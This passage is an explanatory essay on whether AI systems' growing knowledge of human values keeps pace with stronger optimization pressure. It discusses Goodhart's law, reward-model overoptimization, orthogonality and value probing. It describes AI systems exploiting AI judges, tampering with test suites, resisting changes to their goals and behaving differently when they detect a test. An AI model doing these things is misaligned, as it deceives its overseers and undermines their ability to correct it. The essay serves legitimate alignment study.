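# Does a more capable AI's better understanding of human values offset its stronger optimization?

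## The question, and what optimization pressure means

An AI system that pursues an objective works from a stand-in for what people want, such as a score, a learned model of human approval, or a written instruction. The stand-in is never exact. As systems become more capable, they search more effectively for ways to score well, and so find more cases where a high score doesn't match what people want. They also get better at predicting what people would judge good or bad, which ought to make better stand-ins possible. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about whether this better understanding makes up for the more effective search.

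A thought experiment shows the first effect on its own. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, imagines a man in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. The man has an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a specified outcome occurs. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so he holds up a photograph to let its scanners identify his mother's body, and sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the farther her body is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump also has a regret button that makes a reset almost certain when pressed, but a burning beam falls on the man before he can press it.

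The son's true objective is for his mother to be alive and unhurt. The pump optimizes a measurable proxy for this, her distance from the building. Among the ordinary ways of leaving a burning building, getting farther away usually means being safer, but in futures the son would never have thought of, his mother can be far from the building and still be hurt or dead. Patching the proxy doesn't help much. If he forbids futures that scatter the building's materials over a wide volume, his mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The regret button fails for a similar reason, since an unpressed button is only a proxy for a satisfied user.

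Yudkowsky then makes the pump stronger without changing the wish. A nuclear weapon would throw the body farther than a gas explosion, and a more powerful pump could fling it out of the Solar System. Optimization pressure, which increases here, is how hard a system searches for options that score highly on its objective. Precision is how closely the proxy agrees with the true objective on the options the optimizer can reach. A stronger pump reaches more options, so the proxy can lose precision even if it stays the same.

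The question is then whether the precision designers can supply grows as fast as the precision safety requires. Greater capability raises both, the second because it increases optimization pressure. Starting points also matter, because a proxy that is too crude for today's pressure stays too crude if both grow at the same rate. For the Outcome Pump, only the pressure grows, since the device contains no information about mothers, whereas a current language model can predict that the son would object to the explosion. Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 saying that he had never doubted this sort of prediction, and that his essay is about the complexity of the goals a system would need, not about its knowledge.

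### Goodhart's law

Economists described the problem before AI researchers did. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997. Goodhart's law is now best known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

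Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the gap as

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where x is the situation or prompt, y is what the system does, r\* is the true objective and r̃ is the proxy. A gap of the same size everywhere would do no harm, because it would leave the ranking of options unchanged. The damage comes when r̃ is high and r\* is low for the same option, since those are the options toward which a search on r̃ moves.

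Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures into four kinds:

- Regressional: a high proxy score is partly noise, so selecting for the score also selects for the noise.
- Extremal: very high proxy scores occur in unusual conditions, where the relationship that held in ordinary conditions no longer holds.
- Causal: intervening on the proxy, or on something connected to it, breaks the link that made it informative, as when a teacher raises test marks and nobody has learned any more.
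- Adversarial: another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy, as in the perhaps legendary story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

These kinds of failure respond differently to added pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses a regressional case in which the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, with the true score and the noise both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the true score, each extra point on the proxy brings, on average, half a point of true score. The designers gain less than the proxy score indicates, but more search still helps. With extremal failures, more search can turn the gain into a loss. For example, if longer answers are better throughout a proxy's training data and the proxy therefore rewards length without limit, a hard enough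 search will produce answers far longer than anyone wants. The exploding gas main is closest to this kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

Gao and his co-authors did not expect to see the adversarial kind in 2022, because their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues covers systems that do this, by exploiting the biases of an AI judge or tampering with the test suites meant to check their work.

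### Measuring the pressure on a language model

For language models the proxy is often a neural network. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model then learns to give each response a single number, such that the difference between two numbers predicts which response people prefer. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Finally, training adjusts the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy, to maximize

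E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from π_ref, the model before this stage of training, and a smaller β weakens that penalty. Some developers replace the human judges with another AI model, or replace the reward model with an automatic check such as unit tests. These are also proxies. For example, a check on the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation.

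Best-of-n is a simpler way to apply pressure that requires no further training of the policy. The system draws n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one, so a larger n applies more pressure.

KL divergence, the quantity in the penalty term, measures how far the optimized system's behaviour has moved from its starting point. For a starting distribution p and an optimized distribution q, it is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs y drawn from q, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. For example, if optimization restricts a system to outputs that used to make up 1% of its behaviour, without changing their relative frequencies, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

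For best-of-n the divergence follows from a short calculation. Let u be the percentile of an output's proxy score under the starting model, running from 0 to 1. A single draw has u spread evenly over that range, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning outputs gives log n + (n−1)·E[log u], and E[log u] works out at −1/n. Hence

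KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The largest experiment by Gao and colleagues used n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, compared with about 6 nats for n = 1,000. Because the growth is logarithmic, reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion draws. Reinforcement learning can go further with less computation because each training step builds on the already altered policy instead of relying on the original one to produce a rare output.

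Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula behind these figures is an upper bound, close to exact only when the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. KL divergence is a reasonable measure of optimization pressure within one method, but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and his co-authors found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they point out that a policy can drift in directions unrelated to reward.

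Suppose, using invented numbers, that firefighters bring the mother out of the burning building in one in ten possible futures, a gas main explosion throws her out in one in a million, and she stays inside in the rest. The pump draws n futures at random and keeps the one in which she ends up farthest from the building.

| Futures drawn (n) | Firefighters rescue her | Building explodes | She stays inside |
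|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 90% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 60,000 | 94.2% | 5.8% | about 0% |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% | 95.0% | about 0% |

The proxy is the same in every row, but a moderate search nearly always saves her and a very strong one nearly always kills her. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same pattern as common in real best-of-n sampling, where performance first rises and then falls as n grows.

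The table also shows roughly how accurate the proxy must be as optimization pressure grows. A disaster that the proxy ranks too high is unlikely to turn up in n draws only if its chance of turning up in a single draw is far below one in n. With ten times as many draws, the proxy must therefore correctly rank options that are ten times rarer, and a reward model has the least training data on rare options. In this simple setting, value knowledge (the ability to predict what people would judge good or bad) offsets optimization pressure if growing capability extends correct judgements to rarer options at least as fast as the number of draws grows, and if the proxy reflects those judgements.

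### Two standards of success

The precision a system needs depends on what counts as failure. To produce the best possible outcome, it would need the right answer to every question like Yudkowsky's about whether saving the mother would justify losing the family dog, or every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G Minor. Avoiding catastrophe, loosely an outcome so bad that nobody can repair it, requires only that disasters rank below something acceptable. A system could be quite wrong about the dog and still bring the mother out alive. Whether understanding offsets optimization is chiefly a question about avoiding catastrophe, because people can usually correct a system that falls somewhat short of the best outcome, but they can't after a catastrophe.

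It is less clear how low the lower bar is. Yudkowsky writes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", arguing that nobody can predict which values they will need to judge the path a powerful optimizer takes. Taken literally, that would make the two standards the same. It seems too strong for the example, since requiring that the mother end up alive and conscious rules out both the explosion and the broken neck without including any values about Bach. But his harder cases (is a frozen head a person?) suggest that a strong enough search could find outcomes where even the meaning of "alive" is unclear. His pessimism in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* doesn't depend on a high standard. He asks there for much less than exact agreement with human values, only "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1", and he thinks current techniques are not on course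 to meet even that.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, gives a reason to think that an imperfect start can be good enough. An agent with a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences would tend to pass the distortion on to any successor it builds. But a corrigible agent, roughly one that helps its overseers to correct it, would prefer successors that share the overseer's actual preferences, even if its own copy is faulty, so early errors need not persist. *The limits of corrigibility* replies that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what humans value, and that this matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. If that is right, the lower bar also rises with capability.

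## Knowing, representing and being motivated by values

An AI may know what people value and still not act on it. A burglar can predict how a family will feel about losing its silver and take it anyway. Saying that an AI "understands human values" can mean that it predicts people's judgements, that it holds information about them in a usable form, or that its choices depend on them. Better prediction restrains a strong optimizer only if the optimizer's choices depend on what it predicts, so anyone who argues that understanding offsets optimization needs to explain how the AI's predictions would come to guide its choices.

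### Definitions and tests

Researchers can test a system's knowledge of human values by describing outcomes it hasn't seen before, having it predict whether people would judge them good or bad, and comparing its predictions with people's actual judgements. How the system makes its predictions doesn't matter, so even an enormous table of stored answers would pass if it covered the cases. But the choice of cases matters a lot, because a system that predicts judgements about everyday dilemmas almost perfectly may do no better than guessing on the rare options that a strong search finds.

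A value representation is an internal state that carries value knowledge and that other parts of the system, or an observer, can use. Researchers usually test for one first with a probe. They record a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and train a small separate classifier to predict some property from those numbers alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates the method with Othello-GPT, a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, with no description of the rules or the board. Probes recovered the state of the board's 64 squares with an error rate of 1.7%.

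This doesn't yet prove that the model keeps track of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might only record the moves so far, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to work out the board itself. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations so that, say, a black square reads as white, and check whether the model's predicted moves change to fit the altered board. Othello-GPT's predictions did change in this way. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats this kind of result as decisive, because a state represents something only if the wider system uses the information and the state helps to produce behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that it must be possible for a representation to be wrong, for example when an internal state marks a harmful outcome as harmless.

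Information can be present in many parts of a model but used in only a few of them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared probes with interventions on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The interventions showed that the information affected the output at only a small number of locations. The definition above is looser than the philosophers' because it also counts states that only an observer can read. This is useful here because an observer might build a better proxy from information that the system never uses.

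A value motivates a system when the representation of that value determines what the system chooses, including when the choice requires giving something up or nobody is watching. Researchers can again test this with an edit, changing only how good the system represents an option as being and checking whether its choices change. It is difficult to change only that. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses that such edits should change the targeted information without broadly corrupting the rest, since otherwise a changed choice may only be a sign of damage.

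A system must represent a value in some form to be motivated by it. If nothing inside the system varied with whether an outcome was good, its choices couldn't vary with that either. The representation may be crude, scattered over many habits, or inaccurate, as when a kind person misjudges other people's tastes and gives them bad presents. But a system can represent a value without being motivated by it. It can predict people's judgements, and even carry them in a tidy internal state, while using that state only to answer questions about what people think.

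A fourth notion, value identification, means producing a function that rates how good an outcome is and can be used from outside the system. Designers could query this function, check its answers and give it to an optimizer as its proxy. A system that merely knows what people value might answer falsely or not answer at all. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which is about models' reports of their own preferences, warns that training for helpfulness may pull a model's answers toward what the user seems to want, and that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Both concerns also apply to a model that designers ask to rate outcomes. Researchers disagree about how close current language models come to supplying a function good enough to optimize.

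### Hard cases

Read carelessly, the test of motivation wrongly implies that a con artist who understands his victims well is motivated by their values. If he learns that a widow distrusts flattery, he will stop flattering her, so his choices change when his picture of her values changes.

We can test whether the widow's welfare motivates the con artist by holding his own gain fixed. He chooses the scheme he expects to make the most money, and how good she would judge the result matters to him only because it affects his takings. If two schemes have the same takings and the same risk, but one leaves her destitute, he has no reason to prefer the other. A person motivated by her welfare would give up some money to spare her. The definition mentions costly and unobserved choices because a con artist and a friend may behave the same way when kindness is profitable. The same ambiguity arises for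 an AI trained on human approval, because it can use accurate knowledge of human values only to win approval.

A stock example in AI alignment is people who understand why evolution gave them sexual desire and still use contraception. They know that the desire spread because it led to reproduction, and they can reason with that fact. But if a biologist persuaded them that the desire had evolved mainly to hold couples together, they would revise the belief and go on as before, so their representation of what evolution selected for fails the edit test. The example shows that understanding the process that produced one's motives needn't change them. But natural selection has no intentions, including any to instil a wish to reproduce as such, so the example doesn't show that developers who can inspect and retrain a system will fail to give it the motives they want.

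A pretrained language model has so far been trained only to continue text. Given the opening of a story about a kind nurse, it continues the nurse's kindness, and given a torturer, it continues the cruelty. To do this well, it has to predict what each character would want, so it must know a good deal about values. An edit that made an act look better to the character would change the text, but which acts look good depends on who is speaking. The model aims at accurate continuation whichever character it is playing. Its skill at playing nurses is therefore poor evidence that it is kind, just as an actor's skill at playing murderers is poor evidence that the actor is murderous. Developers then train the model further so that, by default, it continues one character, a helpful assistant. If human values now motivate anything, they motivate that character, and the model can still play others.

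A reward model has value knowledge, but it makes no choices, so no value motivates it. Developers commonly build one from a pretrained language model, so it can draw on much of what that model learned about people. It predicts judgements, and outsiders can query it, so it is an attempt at value identification, regardless of how accurate it is.

In a best-of-n system, however, the same reward model's score decides which response the system returns. The score then acts as a motive in the combined system, although the reward model itself hasn't changed. Motivation therefore depends on how a representation connects to the rest of a system, so we can't identify it by examining the representation alone. If the underlying language model holds information about where the score differs from people's judgements, that information affects the choice of response only if it affects the score.

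### Knowing without caring

In "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013), a follow-up to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues that a superintelligence could understand a request and not care what the person meant. He is rejecting an argument that a superintelligence asked to fulfil someone's values can't produce a horrible result. According to that argument, the result would be horrible only if the AI was too stupid to understand, was too weak to comply, or hated the person. A superintelligence is neither stupid nor weak, and it would hate people only if somebody had built it to. Bensinger's objection is that this list leaves out an AI that understands but doesn't care. Superintelligence implies that the AI can model a person's values in full detail, but it doesn't determine which values the AI's decisions serve.

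Bensinger argues that programmers who want an AI to replace its goals with the right ones, once it is clever enough to recognise them, have to build in that instruction before the AI is clever. They also have to supply criteria for recognising the right goals, and if the criteria are slightly off, the AI will follow them anyway. It may later work out exactly what the programmers should have written, but they can't consult it before writing the criteria.

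Critics find this picture incoherent, asking how a machine could outwit the whole human race and yet think that "make humans happy" allows something every human objects to. They expect a machine that confused to make equally gross mistakes elsewhere, for instance when people try to switch it off. But they are treating a difference in goals as an error of understanding. The con artist's victims object to what he does, but that doesn't mean he misunderstands them. The critics do have a point about an AI whose goal really is to do what people mean by their instructions, since a better understanding of what they mean will change what it does.

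Part of Bensinger's case is also outdated, because he assumed that programmers would have to write the goal before the system understood language. Language models learn what people mean by words such as "harm" before developers train them to act as assistants, so developers can use that understanding in that training. This weakens the claim that nobody can consult the AI in advance, but an AI could still understand people's values without being motivated by them.

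In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states the general principle as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and by a final goal he means one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He allows for some exceptions, since a very simple mind may not have room for a complex goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

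David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire supports the thesis. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every truth about what is good and have no motivation to act on them. Bostrom argues that the thesis holds even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivating belief, it might be highly intelligent without ever forming such beliefs, or its makers might build it so unlike a human that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires. Objective moral facts wouldn't refute the thesis either, even if fully grasping them motivated people, because an excellent planner could lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

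Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might still be hard in practice. The thesis therefore refutes the idea that understanding guarantees good behaviour, but it doesn't establish how likely a system that learned from human text and feedback is to end up with decent motives.

His claim about "goal-content integrity" bears more directly on whether an agent would correct a bad goal as it became more intelligent. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Even if it recognises that its designers made a mistake, it has no reason of its own to correct it. There are exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or one whose final goal is to become compassionate.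 The second exception is encouraging for alignment, but it requires the agent to have a good motive to begin with.

### Petersen's route from learning goals to ethics

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen tries to argue from intelligence to ethics using premises that Bostrom accepts. He starts with the difficulty of specifying a goal. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips with no paper left to hold. If a clip counts only when it has some chance of being useful, the machine becomes much less dangerous. Designers can't settle all such questions beforehand, so a superintelligence with anything but the simplest goal must learn what its final goal is.

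Petersen argues that an AI can learn a final goal by revising it for coherence. This answers the objection that a final goal can't be learned. According to the objection, if the AI revises its goal to satisfy a deeper standard, then that standard was already its final goal, and if it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. People often start with a vague aim, such as happiness, and work out what it means by fitting it together with their other aims and their beliefs. Coherence guides them enough to make progress, but it is too formal to count as a goal itself.

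He finds the same kind of reasoning in a value-learning design that Bostrom discusses. The AI considers many candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and averages them according to how likely each is to be the right one. In symbols, the value of a world w is

V(w) = Σ_i P(U_i is right | w) · U_i(w),

where U_i is the i-th candidate. In a system like this, learning more about people can change its choices, because it changes the probabilities. Everything depends on the criterion that defines "right", and Petersen admits that how to specify it is a mystery. If the criterion is what people would endorse, value knowledge improves the AI's behaviour. If the criterion is some measurable stand-in for endorsement, the AI gets better at predicting the stand-in.

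Petersen then turns to coherence over time. Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save money on anaesthetic, she books painful surgery for a Tuesday, but she knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. To avoid this kind of conflict with itself, an agent must treat its future self's goals as continuous with its own. For software that can copy, split and rewrite itself, Petersen sees no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or between a past self and the people who built it. A machine that is still working out its goal will therefore consider why its designers wanted paperclips, and since their goals are entangled with other people's, it will end up considering everyone's. He suggests that making all those goals cohere plausibly just is ethical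 reasoning.

Petersen raises several objections himself. A "coherent Caligula", an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, wants to maximize suffering and never contradicts himself, so the argument needs the claims about identity as well as coherence. Henry Sidgwick's view that the distinction between one person and another is fundamental challenges those claims, because people later benefit from sacrifices they make for their own future but not from those they make for strangers. Petersen replies that software blurs this distinction because it can be duplicated. He has no firm answer to a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many clips as possible of one alloy and one shape. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument needs many plausible claims to all be true.

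The step from the machine to its designers looks like the weakest part of the argument. A machine could learn everything about why its designers wanted paperclips and treat it as only a fact about where its goal came from, much as people treat the origins of sexual desire. Blurring the line between selves won't help unless the machine already gives weight to the other selves. The argument also applies only to a system that is still deliberating about its goals. If training has already made the system pursue high scores from a reward model, it has no vague goal left to clarify by asking what its designers meant.

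### "Merely predicts" or "prefers"

People who apply Bensinger's distinction to language models often say that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Other alignment researchers have challenged them to explain what this means and how they know it. Developers train models to minimize prediction error, but the name of a training objective doesn't show how the trained network works inside. A network could learn to predict text using internal structures that weigh options and choose between them. Further training reliably changes what chat models do, for instance by making them flatter users less, and the researchers who raised the challenge count this as some evidence about motivation. The distinction between predicting and sharing values is unclear even in people, since children seem to acquire moral values partly by learning to predict how others will react and letting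 those predictions guide them.

Some defenders reply that "predictor" describes only a model's output. A language model produces probabilities for the next piece of text, and programmers decide what to do with them. This is true whatever goes on inside the model, so calling it a predictor can't show that it has no preferences.

A more substantial reply compares models with people. A person asked for the recipe for a dangerous chemical might wonder who is asking, weigh the consequences, feel uneasy, and start to answer before thinking better of it. A chat model's refusal depends mostly on whether its first word is "Sorry" or "Here", so whatever motivates it has to fit into a single pass through the network, alongside everything needed to understand the question. Sceptics doubt that so little computation counts as a motivational system. But models that write out long reasoning before they answer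 aren't confined to one pass, and a motive can be simple. For safety, a representation's effects matter more than its resemblance to human wanting.

Others grant that current models care about people's preferences but say the question was always whether they care robustly. A robustly motivated system would have no competing motives, would extend its values correctly to new situations, and would keep to them under much stronger optimization pressure. People who hold this view see jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, as evidence that its present motives are fragile. This seems the best of the replies because it turns an argument about a word into claims researchers can test.

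Some direct evidence comes from inside models. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. They used these choices to give each task a utility score, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the models' activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-reading model did worse, which suggests that the activations carry more than the content of each task.

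The researchers also told the models to play an evil character. Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks an average of 4.52 points below matched harmless ones when Gemma played the default assistant, but 1.15 points above them when it played the evil character. For the probe on the text-reading model, the gap shrank but didn't reverse. The researchers then added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for another. The probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the strength and sign of the edit. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

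"Merely predicts" therefore looks wrong for Gemma's choices between tasks, since an internal evaluation helps determine what the model does. But that evaluation follows the character the model is playing and doesn't represent human values. Pushing Gemma along the same direction while it played the evil character appeared to make it more evil. The evil character can favour harmful tasks only if it can tell them apart from harmless ones, so the relevant knowledge can remain while the evaluation reverses. Gilg and colleagues found no comparable steering effect in Qwen, the larger model, and they don't claim that theirs is the only direction that tracks preferences. The experiment also didn't test whether Gemma would keep to a value when doing so put it at a disadvantage, or when it believed it was unobserved.

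Behavioural studies cover more models but don't reveal the mechanism. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define preferences as stable dispositions to choose, which lets them set aside questions about consciousness. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to begin the task they picked, so that the choice had consequences. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some preferences don't look like ones developers intended. For example, models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would dislike, even though such an answer may help. It is hard to see how these preferences differ from predictions of which task an assistant would pick, as a sceptic might describe them, if the predictions reliably determine what the models then do.

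The evidence on belief is similar. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) note that researchers have lacked a systematic way to test whether concepts like belief apply to language models. They find that describing highly capable models as holding beliefs is useful, and that an inferred belief generally predicts a model's outputs better as capability rises. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) were confident that language models represent the world, but left open whether the models' behaviour is stable enough for desires to explain it. The newer work makes it easier to believe that capable models have preferences of some kind, but we need separate evidence to tell whether those preferences are for what people value.

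### Two meanings of "human values"

People in these debates also use "human values" in two senses. Expressed values are the judgements people give when asked whether an outcome is good or what they would do. Reflective values are the conclusions they would reach with full information, unlimited time to think and a fair hearing for arguments nobody has yet made. Yudkowsky's proposal for reflective values is "coherent extrapolated volition", which Petersen points out is close to moral theories in which rightness depends on what an ideal observer would approve.

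A model can know the values people express without knowing the values they would hold on reflection. Imagine a language model trained only on the writings of a society in which nearly everyone accepts slavery. It could predict that society's moral judgements almost perfectly, including the judgement that slavery is acceptable. Suppose that the society's members would reject slavery on reflection. The training text may contain premises that support this conclusion, such as a rule about treating others as one would wish to be treated, but the model would have to construct an argument that the writers never made, which is closer to original research than to predicting answers. The test for value knowledge also can't be applied here, because there are no ideally reflective people whose answers researchers could compare with the model's.

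Present societies may be in a similar position. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that, given humanity's moral track record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They also discuss arguments that some human values are suspect because of how natural selection shaped them. If that is right, an AI could predict people's expressed values perfectly, base all its choices on them, and still do something terrible that everyone approved of.

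For many tasks, the difference between the values people express and those they would hold on reflection hardly matters. Someone who asks an AI to cure a disease without killing the patients doesn't need a theory of ideal reflection, and nobody would favour the exploding gas main after thinking it over. But a strong optimizer can reach situations that no one has judged, or about which people's answers change with the wording of the question, as they might for Yudkowsky's frozen head. Expressed values don't settle these cases, and any way of extending them relies on a view about which further judgements would be improvements. The claim that models know human values is therefore better supported for ordinary outcomes than for the unusual ones that strong optimization makes reachable.

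Some participants in the debate doubt that reflective values are well defined. People might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first, or on whether the idealization made them better informed or more compassionate, so there may be no single answer for an AI to know. Someone also has to decide what counts as improving a person's judgement. A language model can offer an opinion, but unless it does its own moral reasoning, it will be predicting what people already say about good judgement, which is another expressed value.

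## The argument that value knowledge grows with capability

Language models can already predict that the son would object to the exploding gas main, and optimists expect this kind of understanding to grow with capability. In their view, a system clever enough to find terrible ways of scoring well will also be clever enough to know that people would find them terrible. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

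1. Predicting people is part of general capability.
2. Value knowledge therefore rises as capability rises.
3. The system's choices draw on that knowledge.
4. The errors that remain in the knowledge, on the options the system can reach, shrink at least as fast as optimization pressure grows.

The first premise is plausible because people make up so much of the world. A system that negotiates contracts or forecasts elections will do badly if it can't tell what people want, and a reasoning flaw that spoiled its predictions about people would probably spoil other predictions too. This doesn't apply to narrow systems, since a program can be very good at predicting how proteins fold without any information about people's preferences. The second premise also doesn't follow directly from the first, because predicting what people do is different from predicting what they would judge good. A model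 could predict gamblers' bets exactly and contain nothing about whether they are glad to have placed them. This gap is small for language models, because they are trained on text in which people describe their regrets as well as their actions.

The third and fourth premises are independent, and the argument needs both. Suppose a news site's recommender system has a flawless model of what readers would call worth reading, but ranks articles by how long they keep readers on the site. The fourth premise holds but the third fails, and a more capable system will only find articles that keep readers there longer. Now suppose the site ranks headlines by predicted worth instead, but the model wrongly gives top marks to one headline in a million, and the system generates ten million candidates for each slot. The third premise now holds, because the system's choices depend on what it knows about readers.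 The fourth fails because the search is too strong for that knowledge, and readers will see one of the mistakes nearly every time.

Suppose a best-of-n system draws n options, and a small fraction of options are disasters that it wrongly ranks above everything acceptable. It returns a disaster whenever it draws at least one. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how fast that fraction must shrink to offset a larger n. It starts with one such option in a million and compares two rates of improvement.

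| Options drawn (n) | Chance of disaster if errors become ten times rarer at each step | Chance of disaster if errors become half as common at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 11.8% |

In the right-hand column, the system becomes more dangerous even though its value knowledge improves at every step. The danger also depends on the starting error rate. If the system started with one misranked disaster in a thousand options instead of one in a million, the left-hand column would be about 63% in every row.

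### Could a superintelligence lack common sense?

Some people defend the argument by denying that the dangerous machine could exist. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Melanie Mitchell (2019), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, responds to an example from Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook. Russell imagines a superintelligent climate control system, tasked with restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, that concludes it should reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell replies that human intelligence is tightly bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self, so nobody should expect to build the intelligence alone and then insert an objective. In her view, a generally intelligent machine's goals would develop along with the rest of its mind, through living in human society, and its common sense and social judgement would temper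 how it pursued them. She says she can't prove this.

Mitchell put the point more sharply in a 2021 debate with Russell. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she argued that a machine isn't truly intelligent unless it understands what people mean by incomplete instructions. A machine that used up all the energy in the universe to finish a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, she said, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman.

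The same account suggests that Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligence". Russell meant the ability to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many possible goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful or benevolent. If so, a climate AI that can outplan everyone would be just as dangerous even if Mitchell won the argument over the word.

But part of Mitchell's case doesn't depend on the word. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that "pure rationality" can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's objectives. If that holds for all possible minds, it supports the first three premises, because a machine that became more capable would also learn more about human values, and that knowledge would influence its choices. But the evidence comes from only one kind of mind,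 which evolved in social groups, and even people can be skilled without being decent, as con artists are. Language models fit her picture only partly. They learned about values from human culture, but developers then train them further in a way that looks a good deal like inserting an objective.

Her argument helps less with the fourth premise. Human common sense works well for the options humans think of. A system that searches much harder will have to judge options that no society has ever needed common sense about, and even a perfect human upbringing wouldn't prepare it for all of them.

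Mitchell also doubts how well existing machines understand human values. Her 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, uses truthfulness as an example. People want AI systems to tell the truth, but also to protect privacy, avoid insults and keep people safe, and it is hard to specify when each consideration should take priority. She calls getting machines to grasp humanlike concepts the most important open problem in AI. Language models have improved enormously since then, so the column is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that her defence of superintelligence did not include a claim that value knowledge comes easily.

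### Millidge's case that judging is easier than doing

According to *A central AI alignment problem*, one of the field's main challenges is that capabilities generalize better than alignment. The fear is that an AI's skills will carry over to situations far outside its training but its good behaviour won't. Beren Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He was reacting to a conjecture in a paper on RLHF that a reward model, which only has to judge outputs, usually generalizes better than the policy that has to produce them. He thinks this is true quite generally, so an AI's ability to judge outcomes should stay ahead of its ability to bring them about.

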